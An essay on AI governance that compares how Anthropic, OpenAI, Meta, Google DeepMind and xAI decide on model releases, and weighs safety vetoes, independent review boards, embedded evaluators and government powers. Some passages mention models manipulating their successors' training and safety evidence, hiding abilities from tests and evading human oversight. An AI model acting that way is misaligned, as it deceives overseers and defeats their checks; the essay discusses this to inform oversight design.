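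The policy that replaced it in 2026 gives the trust a direct role in some decisions. Anthropic now publishes risk reports and promises to explain in them whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. If it goes ahead with a model partly because the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the trust must both approve the report, according to Williams and Freund. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval of the reviewers.

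For most other purposes, the trust acts through its power over the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the plan was for a board of seven, with four seats belonging to the trust.

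The trust fully controls only three of those four seats. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains that the trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. According to the article, the founders were expected to control the committee, and KSL reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, would sit on it.

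The founders control the shareholder vote that elects the remaining three directors. A company set up for the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the founders decide by majority how to vote that share. Four founders who agree can therefore choose all three directors, even if every other shareholder objects.

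Suppose the trust wants the board to stop a release that the founders support. It can replace its three directors with people who share its view, which gives it three votes out of seven. If the three directors elected with the founders' votes support the release, the seventh decides. If that seat is empty because the two sides can't agree on a candidate, the vote is tied at three to three and the motion to stop the release fails. The trust can't be sure of stopping the release. It also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. But the founders can't be sure of winning either, because directors don't have to vote as the people who elected them would like.

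People also disagree about how easy it would be to get rid of the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post written before the prospectus, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it on terms that Anthropic hadn't published. In June 2026 Fortune described an academic paper's argument that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust if they had the support of employees, who have their own class of voting shares for certain matters. He also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. Stokel-Walker emphasises that the structure would be hard to change because several groups would have to agree. If founders and employees usually agree, this requirement protects the trust better from outside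 investors than from the people who run the company.

Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for such decisions to go to the board.

The structure does help managers who want to delay a profitable model. Investors can't vote them out, and the company warns in its prospectus that it may make decisions that hurt its share price. Directors of a public benefit corporation also have more legal freedom to put the public first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter, an ordinary company when Elon Musk made a very high offer for it. He said its directors would have breached their duties by refusing the offer on the grounds that Musk would run the site unfairly. These protections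 strengthen the case for trusting Anthropic with the decision, but only if its managers judge the risks correctly.

### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published

Meta is clearer about who approves a release. Under its 2026 framework, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment, so it is unclear whether the director can approve a model alone. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the director.

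Meta says it is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they choose. Reports would go to the company's internal governance staff and to both of these officers, so an employee who believed the officers had wrongly approved a model would be complaining partly to the people who approved it. Meta describes the board's role as general oversight of product and regulatory compliance.

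Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required an "appropriate" corporate governance body to judge whether a model was safe enough before general release. It gave several internal councils as examples but did not specify which would decide.

xAI's 2025 framework made particular employees responsible for particular risks but didn't name anyone with the final say over a release. In December 2025 METR found some commitment to accountability in all twelve of the policies it surveyed. Google DeepMind and xAI had both set conditions for halting a release, but only Google DeepMind had also set conditions for halting development. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, where Musk is chief executive, and The Straits Times noted that SpaceX's recent share sale had concentrated power in his hands.

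These differences affect the argument that a developer answers for its decisions. After a disaster, a court or parliament could quickly identify which two officers at Meta to question, but at Google DeepMind or xAI it would first have to find out who had made the decision.

### What directors know and how quickly they can act

Directors depend on managers for most of what they know about a model. OpenAI's managers brief its safety committee, so the committee may not hear about a worrying result unless a manager mentions it or a member asks the right question.

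Many of the directors also have other demanding jobs. When the OpenAI committee became independent, its chair, Zico Kolter, was running the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and another member, Adam D'Angelo, was chief executive of Quora. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL named its two members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. People with such experience may be good at questioning managers, but they have little time to examine test results themselves. OpenAI began releasing Astra only two days after it confirmed the Critical rating. A director who hadn't followed the work beforehand could hardly have reached an independent view in that time.

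Overlapping boards give directors more information but make it harder for them to stay independent. Many directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company it oversees. They hear about the company's plans early, but then have to judge for the foundation plans they may have approved for the company. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, thinks the 2025 settlement offers better protection than earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also owns 26% of the company, so it gains from successful releases even if its directors don't.

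OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, is a nonvoting observer on the company's board, so he can learn what the company plans without having to approve it first.

The power to appoint directors is also a slow way to stop a release. Gadinis said that Anthropic's trust can't determine its directors' everyday decisions and would have to remove them if it disagreed. The trustees would have to learn of the planned release, agree that it was wrong, find new directors and wait for them to persuade the rest of the board. By then, millions of people might be using the model. This power is better suited to dealing with a company whose standards are slipping over several years. OpenAI's committee can act on a single release, as long as it hears about the problem in time.

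Directors who use their power over a company's leaders may also lose their seats. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 lost theirs when he returned a few days later.

Whoever appoints the directors also has to be independent. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped choose the first trustees, who may therefore believe in the company's mission or be reluctant to oppose the founders.

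### Internal use without a board decision

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A committee that can only block releases has no power over the model during that time, even though the model may already be writing code, running experiments and helping to build its successor.

The companies' policies cover internal use only in part. OpenAI's 2026 governance document covers released models, and internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. Its Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, but the chief executive still makes the decision. Meta counts internal use as deployment, so the same two officers appear to be in charge of it. It also promises to assess the risks of internal use regularly and to give the authorities a summary where appropriate.

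A developer's internal use of its models can undermine the argument that it knows them best. Anthropic warns that a model widely used inside an AI company could manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. If that happened, the developer would be confident in its new model because of manipulated evidence. Outsiders who relied on the same evidence would also be misled, but those who ran their own tests might notice the problem.

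Employees can also misuse a model that isn't available to the public. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, companies prevent anyone inside, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on how employees may use it. This is one of the measures Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but hasn't promised to adopt alone. It is also hard to combine with a system in which the chief executive makes the final decision, because someone else needs the authority to enforce the rules against him.

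Developers are under strong commercial pressure to use their models internally. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A board that examined only releases would miss the decisions about internal use that this plan depends on.

### Whether safety staff should have a veto

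Developers could give more weight to the people who know a model best by letting them block it. Critics of OpenAI's framework have proposed that the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the company's preparedness team each have a veto over developing and releasing models. The chief executive would then need their agreement. Under the present rules, safety staff can only try to persuade him, and he may have promised investors a release that month.

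The reply to this proposal is that a veto would change who gets the job. A chief executive who has to give someone the power to stop any release will be tempted to choose a person who would rarely use it. Without a veto, the company might appoint a more independent expert, who might notice dangers that a more agreeable colleague would miss. Although that expert could only argue against a release, they may prevent more harm than someone who has the power to block it but sees nothing wrong.

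Some invented numbers show when this reply works. Suppose that an independent adviser without a veto notices 8 out of 10 dangerous models and persuades the chief executive to hold back half of those. The adviser stops 4. Someone with a veto stops every dangerous model that he or she notices. If that person notices 5 in 10, the veto is an improvement, but if the company has picked someone who notices only 3, it makes things worse. In general, the veto helps if

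share noticed with a veto > share noticed without one × chance of persuading the chief executive.

If the chief executive accepts only a quarter of the adviser's warnings, the adviser stops 2 in 10 dangerous models, and even the weaker veto-holder does better. A veto is therefore most useful where leaders tend to ignore advice, but those leaders also have the most reason to appoint someone who won't use it.

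Two cases suggest how companies fill such posts, though they are too few to settle the question. In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared in release decisions, was Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder can refuse the chief executive more easily than most employees can, but he also stands to gain a lot if the company succeeds. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Kaplan's holding at about 242 million shares in September 2026, although the founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth.

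OpenAI's head of preparedness had no veto, but the company still didn't keep an expert in the post for long. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry, then head of preparedness, in mid-2024. Two senior executives took over his responsibilities, but one later left and the other moved to lead recruiting. In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising the post at $550,000 a year plus equity. If managers can reassign the head of preparedness, they could also reassign one who used a veto against their wishes.

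A veto over releases would work better if the chief executive didn't control who holds it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could appoint the head of preparedness for a fixed term, and only the committee could dismiss that person. The company could also pay the head of preparedness a salary without equity, so that they wouldn't profit from the releases they judge. But someone whom managers can't remove might block useful models for fear of being blamed for an accident, and patients or customers would lose the benefits.

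A weaker veto could avoid some of these problems. The head of preparedness could stop a release, and the chief executive could overrule that decision only in writing, after the committee had read both sides' reasons. Because the chief executive would still have the final say over the head of preparedness, he would have less reason to choose someone compliant for the job. The committee would also hear about serious disagreements while it could still halt the release. If the rule also applied before employees could start using a model, the committee would learn of disputes over internal use too.

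## The case for independent review boards and outside monitors

A head of preparedness who tries to stop a release has to oppose colleagues who have worked on the model for months. A member of an independent review board would find it easier to say no, because their pay wouldn't depend on the release and they wouldn't have promised investors anything. Supporters of independent review think this independence matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a developer can then, in good faith, interpret it in whichever way suits the business.

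Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that could automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. When the evidence is uncertain, a developer that decides alone whether its models have crossed its own threshold has a reason to conclude that they haven't.

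Supporters also want reviewers to publish their reasons, so that each decision guides later ones. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, but no outsider can tell what that requires. Suppose a board had examined GPT-6 Astra and ruled that a model able to hide its abilities from tests may not go on general release until monitors reliably catch it doing so. The next developer would know what it had to show. British courts defined "reasonably practicable" this way, case by case. Published reasons would also reveal whether a board treated similar models differently.

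Review can improve a developer's argument even when the reviewer accepts its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the release, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

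In both cases, however, the models had existed for months before METR published its findings. Its verdict on the July models appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. These reviews show that outsiders can find faults in a developer's reasoning, but not that they can do so in time to affect a release.

### Designing a board for release decisions

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divide the task into five choices: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. They wrote about AI companies' ethics boards in general, but each choice affects whether a board could stop a model.

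The board needs a rule for which models it reviews. If the developer picks them, it can leave out those likely to draw objections. A safer rule would send the board every model that reaches a capability threshold or clearly beats its predecessor on tests of dangerous abilities, and let the board choose to review others. The rule should cover internal deployment and publication of weights as well as general release. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could also receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer could then tell the board about a test result that managers had left out.

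A board inside the company gets information more easily, but managers can dissolve it. An outside board can sign a contract with the company that makes its decisions binding. Schuett and colleagues point out that even then, the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores the board is liability for breach of contract. If a release would earn $500 million and the penalty is $50 million, the company can pay and go ahead. To prevent this, the penalty would have to rise with the money at stake, or a law would have to back the board's decisions.

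Most boards need technical, ethical and legal expertise. A board that rules on model releases would also need people who know the systems at risk, such as hospital networks or laboratories that handle pathogens. Schuett and colleagues favour having a special committee choose the first members and letting the board choose their successors. They would allow members to be removed only for a serious reason and by a large majority, and never because of how they voted.

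Their paper also considers letting the company's directors override the review board if they reach the same majority as the board did. If the board opposed a release, the directors would have to vote openly against a published warning to go ahead, and would find it harder to claim later that they hadn't been warned.

The board needs money that the company can't withdraw and its own ways of getting information. Managers can delay documents or bury an important result in a very long one, so a board would do better with technical staff who already work inside the developer and know what to ask for.

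### What the board would see, and how long it would have

The board should see what the developer's own risk team sees. That includes tests of a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, tests of the safeguards, records of incidents during internal use, and written objections from staff. It should also get the equivalent results for the previous model, or it can't tell what the new one adds.

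Giving a board enough time is harder. METR's largest review inside Anthropic took about 11 weeks. It examined the speed of the company's research rather than one particular release, but a board that took that long over each model would still be working when the next one was nearly ready. At the other extreme, OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after confirming the model's Critical rating. If a board followed each model from the start of training, only the tests of the finished version would remain at the end, and two or three weeks might be enough for most models.

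The board must also be able to meet at short notice. Google's 2019 council planned four meetings a year. On that schedule, a developer that released a model every three months would get at most one meeting per model. The bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, require eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings but only two days' notice for remote ones. A developer should be able to tighten safeguards or switch a model off without waiting for any meeting.

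If members disagree, the voting rule can matter more than their expertise. Suppose a board has five members who judge independently. Each votes to stop a dangerous model with probability 70%, and wrongly votes to stop a safe one with probability 20%. If p is the probability that one member votes to stop, the chance that at least k of the five do so is

the sum, for j from k to 5, of C(5, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ,

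where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of five.

| Votes needed to stop a release | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 2 | 97% | 26% |
| 3 | 84% | 6% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.03% |

A review board will let most dangerous models through if stopping a release requires a unanimous vote, and will hold back most safe ones if any single member can stop it. In practice the two rules would differ less, because members read the same documents and make some of the same mistakes. If the developer conceals the most worrying result, every member may miss the danger.

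The numbers are a reason to require more votes to block a release than to delay it. Two votes could delay a model for a month while the developer answers the objections. The board would then delay about a quarter of safe models, but only briefly. Holding a model back for longer could require three votes.

The rules also need to settle what happens if the board misses its deadline. If the release goes ahead, the developer gains by supplying information slowly. If the release waits, an indecisive board can keep a useful model from everyone. If the review period started only once the developer had submitted a complete file, the developer would no longer gain by stalling, and the deadline would still limit how long the board could take.

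### The record of research ethics boards and algorithm review boards

Research ethics boards, which Americans call institutional review boards, have the kind of authority that supporters of independent AI review want. Hospitals and universities generally can't begin experiments on people until a board approves. Scientists complain about the boards but accept their authority to reject a study.

When a study ran at several hospitals in the United States, each hospital's board could review it separately, which led to inconsistent decisions and delays. If ten boards each have a 90% chance of accepting a plan as written, the chance that all ten accept it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Usually, then, at least one board will ask for changes, which the others may then have to approve, and the whole study has to wait for the slowest board. Since 2020, US rules have required most federally funded studies at several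 American sites to use a single board. AI developers sell one model in many countries, so having a separate board in each country would cause the same problems.

Existing research ethics boards would need a new mandate to review AI releases, because they oversee research and most companies don't need their approval to sell a product. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science. None thought these boards were enough to ensure responsible use of AI.

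Eight of the 17 described a separate board that reviewed their organisation's algorithms. Four of these boards were in health care, two in finance, one in government and one in technology. Five could make decisions, by majority, unanimity, consensus or a ruling of the co-chairs. The other three, including the technology board, had no decision power. Both finance boards reviewed every model, examined riskier ones more closely, and approved models by consensus. Finance had a long tradition of checking its models before AI became popular.

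It is hard to tell how well these boards work. Four of the eight had no settled measure of success. One finance board measured success by the absence of public failures, which a careless board could also achieve by luck. Some boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was difficult to get timely work from people whose main job came first. Hadley and colleagues concluded that review boards were among the more effective kinds of internal oversight, and that the conflict with profit was the greatest obstacle to responsible AI in general. They based these conclusions on the opinions of a small group chosen for their involvement in such work. Nobody compared accidents at organisations with and without boards.

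### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the closest precedent for an outside body that can overrule a large technology company. According to Schuett and colleagues, Meta pays into a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that hires the board's members. In 2023 the board had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year, and members worked part-time for a reported six-figure salary. They decide cases by a majority of those present and may not abstain.

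In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (July 2026), board members Yoshino and Lemos counted more than 200 decisions binding Meta on whether posts should stay up, and more than 300 nonbinding recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

Those figures show that a company will obey an outside body when doing so costs it little. Restoring or deleting one post costs Meta almost nothing, but withholding a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars. The 75% also includes recommendations that Meta adopted only in part, and it may have chosen the easier parts.

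Yoshino and Lemos advise AI companies to set up oversight bodies with irrevocable funding and members from around the world, who would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for misconduct or a similar cause. They say the company should have to respond publicly to every decision and recommendation. They compare this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees serve one-year terms under an agreement that Anthropic hasn't published. They also cite Suzanne Nossel, a colleague on the board, who objects in Just Security that nothing enforces the "constitution" of principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and that the document doesn't recognise the rights of Claude's users.

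They add that a board needs standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board relies on international human rights law, which most governments had accepted long before Facebook existed. No comparable body of law sets a limit on how much catastrophic risk a model may pose. A review board for AI would have to apply the developer's policy, which the developer can rewrite, or wait for a government to set one.

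### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and closed it a week later. Employees had petitioned Google to remove two of the eight members, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, publicly resigned. The council had planned to publish summaries of its discussions, but it closed before publishing any. Schuett and colleagues infer from this that a company's choice of the first members can decide whether a board survives.

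Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an 11-member board on AI and policing for three years, with two official meetings a year. In June 2022, nine members resigned after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Because the board could only advise, resignation was the strongest protest its members had, and it left most of the independent critics with no further role inside the company. A board with the power to delay a product would have had a less drastic way to object.

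### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and publish their own conclusions.

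Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The lack of access to architecture could matter if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

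Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle tier of evaluators who can publish without approval but see less than METR. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. Someone familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

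UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. But those inspectors work for an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR can only tell Anthropic and the public what it thinks.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of the models acting against the companies' intentions. In the autumn, METR looked more closely at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with staff. This review began before the September promise and was separate from it.

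METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's staff disagreed about some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this review, Anthropic could cut any information that wasn't already public, a much broader right than it has over METR's embedded team.

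### The White House accord and the state laws

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it gives an auditor who disapproves of a model no right to stop the release. A board committee could stop a release only if the company gave it the power to do so.

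California has done more to regulate AI auditors than to require companies to use them. SB 813 became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It requires the state to certify independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety, by January 2028 (The Next Web, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). A second law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The register starts in 2029, and neither law requires developers to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

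California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois (SB 315) have since adopted similar laws. Laws like these produce evidence about a release but don't require a reviewer to approve the release.

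In November, California officials and four outside experts recommended much stricter rules. The state would set minimum standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verifiers would monitor developers continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state, not the verifiers, could order a shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

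| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | What the outside reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team inside Anthropic | At work since October | Report publicly, with limited redactions |
| SecureBio's reviews for Anthropic | Under way | Report publicly if Anthropic agrees |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Promised in September | Report, if OpenAI matches Anthropic's terms |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Report; no enforceable right to block or delay |
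| SB 813 | Law; certification by January 2028 | Report, if a developer asks for a review |
| AB 1405 | Law; register from 2029 | Nothing new; the law regulates the auditors |
| California's November proposals | Need legislation | Report to the state, which could order an emergency shutdown |

None of these arrangements lets an outside reviewer block or delay a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt one, but it belongs to the foundation that controls the company. Wiblin, who supports the November proposals, notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature would not return until 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to follow the proposals through. Part of the industry may not resist. WPXI reported that Dario Amodei, in an essay after Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, called for mandatory testing by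 government agencies or organisations they license.

Reporting by outside monitors can still change a release. If METR published a warning the week before a launch, the developer's customers, insurers and directors would read it. But a developer that expects criticism can release the model before the warning is published. Giving monitors the right to delay a release, even by two weeks, would prevent that.

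### Reviewers who depend on the companies they review

The most common objection to outside review is that reviewers will come to serve the companies that pay them or give them access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

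METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but it accepts access to models and free use of them. Its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, and The Next Web noted that METR spent them on a model from the family involved in the attack. Commercial reviewers have more money at stake. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, ten times the Oversight Board's budget. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to want releases to go ahead.

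METR's record suggests that a reviewer can resist this pressure. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, later got the access for its embedded team, and then questioned the company's reading of its own threshold in November. But METR is unusual because it could lose Anthropic's cooperation without losing its income.

The best remedy is to separate paying for a review from choosing the reviewer. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes a strict reviewer can choose a different one the next year. California's experts suggested that state officials assign evaluators to companies, and that the state be able to revoke the licence of any evaluator that loses its independence. Developers could still pay the fees, but a reviewer would gain nothing by being lenient. A review board could be funded through a trust, as the Oversight Board is, provided the money lasts longer than any one dispute.

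### Too few people who understand the models

METR has six people inside one developer. Giving each of the five leading developers a team that size would take about 30 people, all of whom would need to understand frontier models nearly as well as the people who build them. Developers want to hire the same people and can pay them far more than a non-profit can. *Trust but Verify* had 13 authors and five advisers; one author has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

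Supporters can reply that testing a model and judging the results are separate jobs. A small number of specialists could run the tests, while a board of scientists, lawyers and security experts decided whether the results justified a release. Many errors can be found without deep knowledge of AI. For example, anyone used to reading surveys could have noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Schuett and colleagues also suggest that one outside board could serve several companies, so that it could gain experience and each developer wouldn't have to recruit its own.

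A shared board's blind spots would affect every developer. The shortage of reviewers would also get worse if the law made reviews compulsory before enough people could do them. States would then have to delay models or license unqualified reviewers, and they could easily do the latter without anyone noticing.

### Evidence that the public can't see

METR's November assessment omits most of the evidence behind its conclusions, so readers have to take them on trust. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the cuts made it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up too, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

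That defence is reasonable, but a company could use it to hide almost anything embarrassing about its research. METR could protect readers to some extent because it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but not whether METR interpreted it correctly.

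The better answer is to let someone else with authority see the full version. Under California's proposals, regulators would get the unredacted findings, so at least two independent groups would have read the same evidence. A review board could also give regulators its full findings and publish its reasons in general terms. Its decisions would be somewhat less useful as precedent, because a developer can't learn much from a decision whose main reason is secret.

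### Who answers for a bad release

If a developer, a team of evaluators and a board all approve a model that then causes a disaster, each can blame the others. The developer's own staff may also take less care when they expect someone else to check their work. If the staff catch 80% of dangerous models and a board catches half of those they miss, together they catch 90%. But if the staff relax because the board exists and catch only 60%, the combined total falls to 80%, the same as the staff would have caught without a board. If they relax any further, the public is less safe than it would be without the board.

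Anthropic says that embedded evaluators don't reduce its accountability for the safety of its models. A court might still treat a company more leniently if its reviewers had found nothing wrong. Moses explains that under SB 813, a completed audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone sued the developer. That gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits but doesn't guarantee that an audit will protect them.

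The most convincing reply is to give each participant a duty that nobody else shares. The developer would be responsible for providing accurate and complete evidence and would remain liable for any harm, whatever the board decided. The evaluators would be responsible for their tests, and the board for its published reasons. After an accident, investigators could then find out whether the developer hid a result, the evaluators missed it or the board ignored it. A board that can only advise is the hardest to hold responsible, because its members can always say that the company made the decision.

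## The case for a government power to block a model

A review board with a binding contract can stop only the company that signed it. If four developers hold back a dangerous kind of model and a fifth releases one, the public is hardly any safer. Only a state can apply one decision to every developer in its territory, including those that never wanted a review, and penalise any that ignore it.

Supporters also want the public to have a say because it bears much of the harm. People who could die in an engineered epidemic have no vote on a developer's board, but in a democracy they can vote out a government that approved the model. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before the public gets them. The comparison works better for medicines than for cars, because American carmakers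 certify their own cars as safe and regulators order recalls afterwards.

Governments also know things that developers don't. To estimate the risk from a model that could help people make chemical weapons, a developer has to guess how many groups want to make them. An intelligence agency may have a much better estimate. It may also know which flaws in a power grid haven't been fixed. The agency can't publish this information, but it can share it with a government reviewer.

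However, a state can't bind developers abroad. The United States could ban a Chinese model from its market, but Americans could still download published weights. President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers that tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would protect the American lead and give companies time to be careful.

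### Executive Order 14409

Until June 2026, the US government tested new models only when their developers agreed to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, ran the tests, and in May it extended its agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

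On 2 June Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave intelligence and security agencies a larger role. It tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because this limited release comes first.

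An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order relies on the president's authority over federal agencies and creates no new power over companies. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn why the NSA had designated its model. The order gives nobody a right to sue, but on paper a developer doesn't need one because it can decline to take part. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the arrangement "voluntary in form".

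Taking part directly delays a developer by up to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that, because participation is voluntary, the government may never see some dangerous models. The order left "covered frontier model" undefined and provided no new money.

### The order that shut down Fable 5

Ten days later the same administration used a compulsory power. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

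The government cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's country. It is unclear whether these rules apply to a hosted model like Fable 5, because a user abroad receives its answers while the model stays on a server in the United States.

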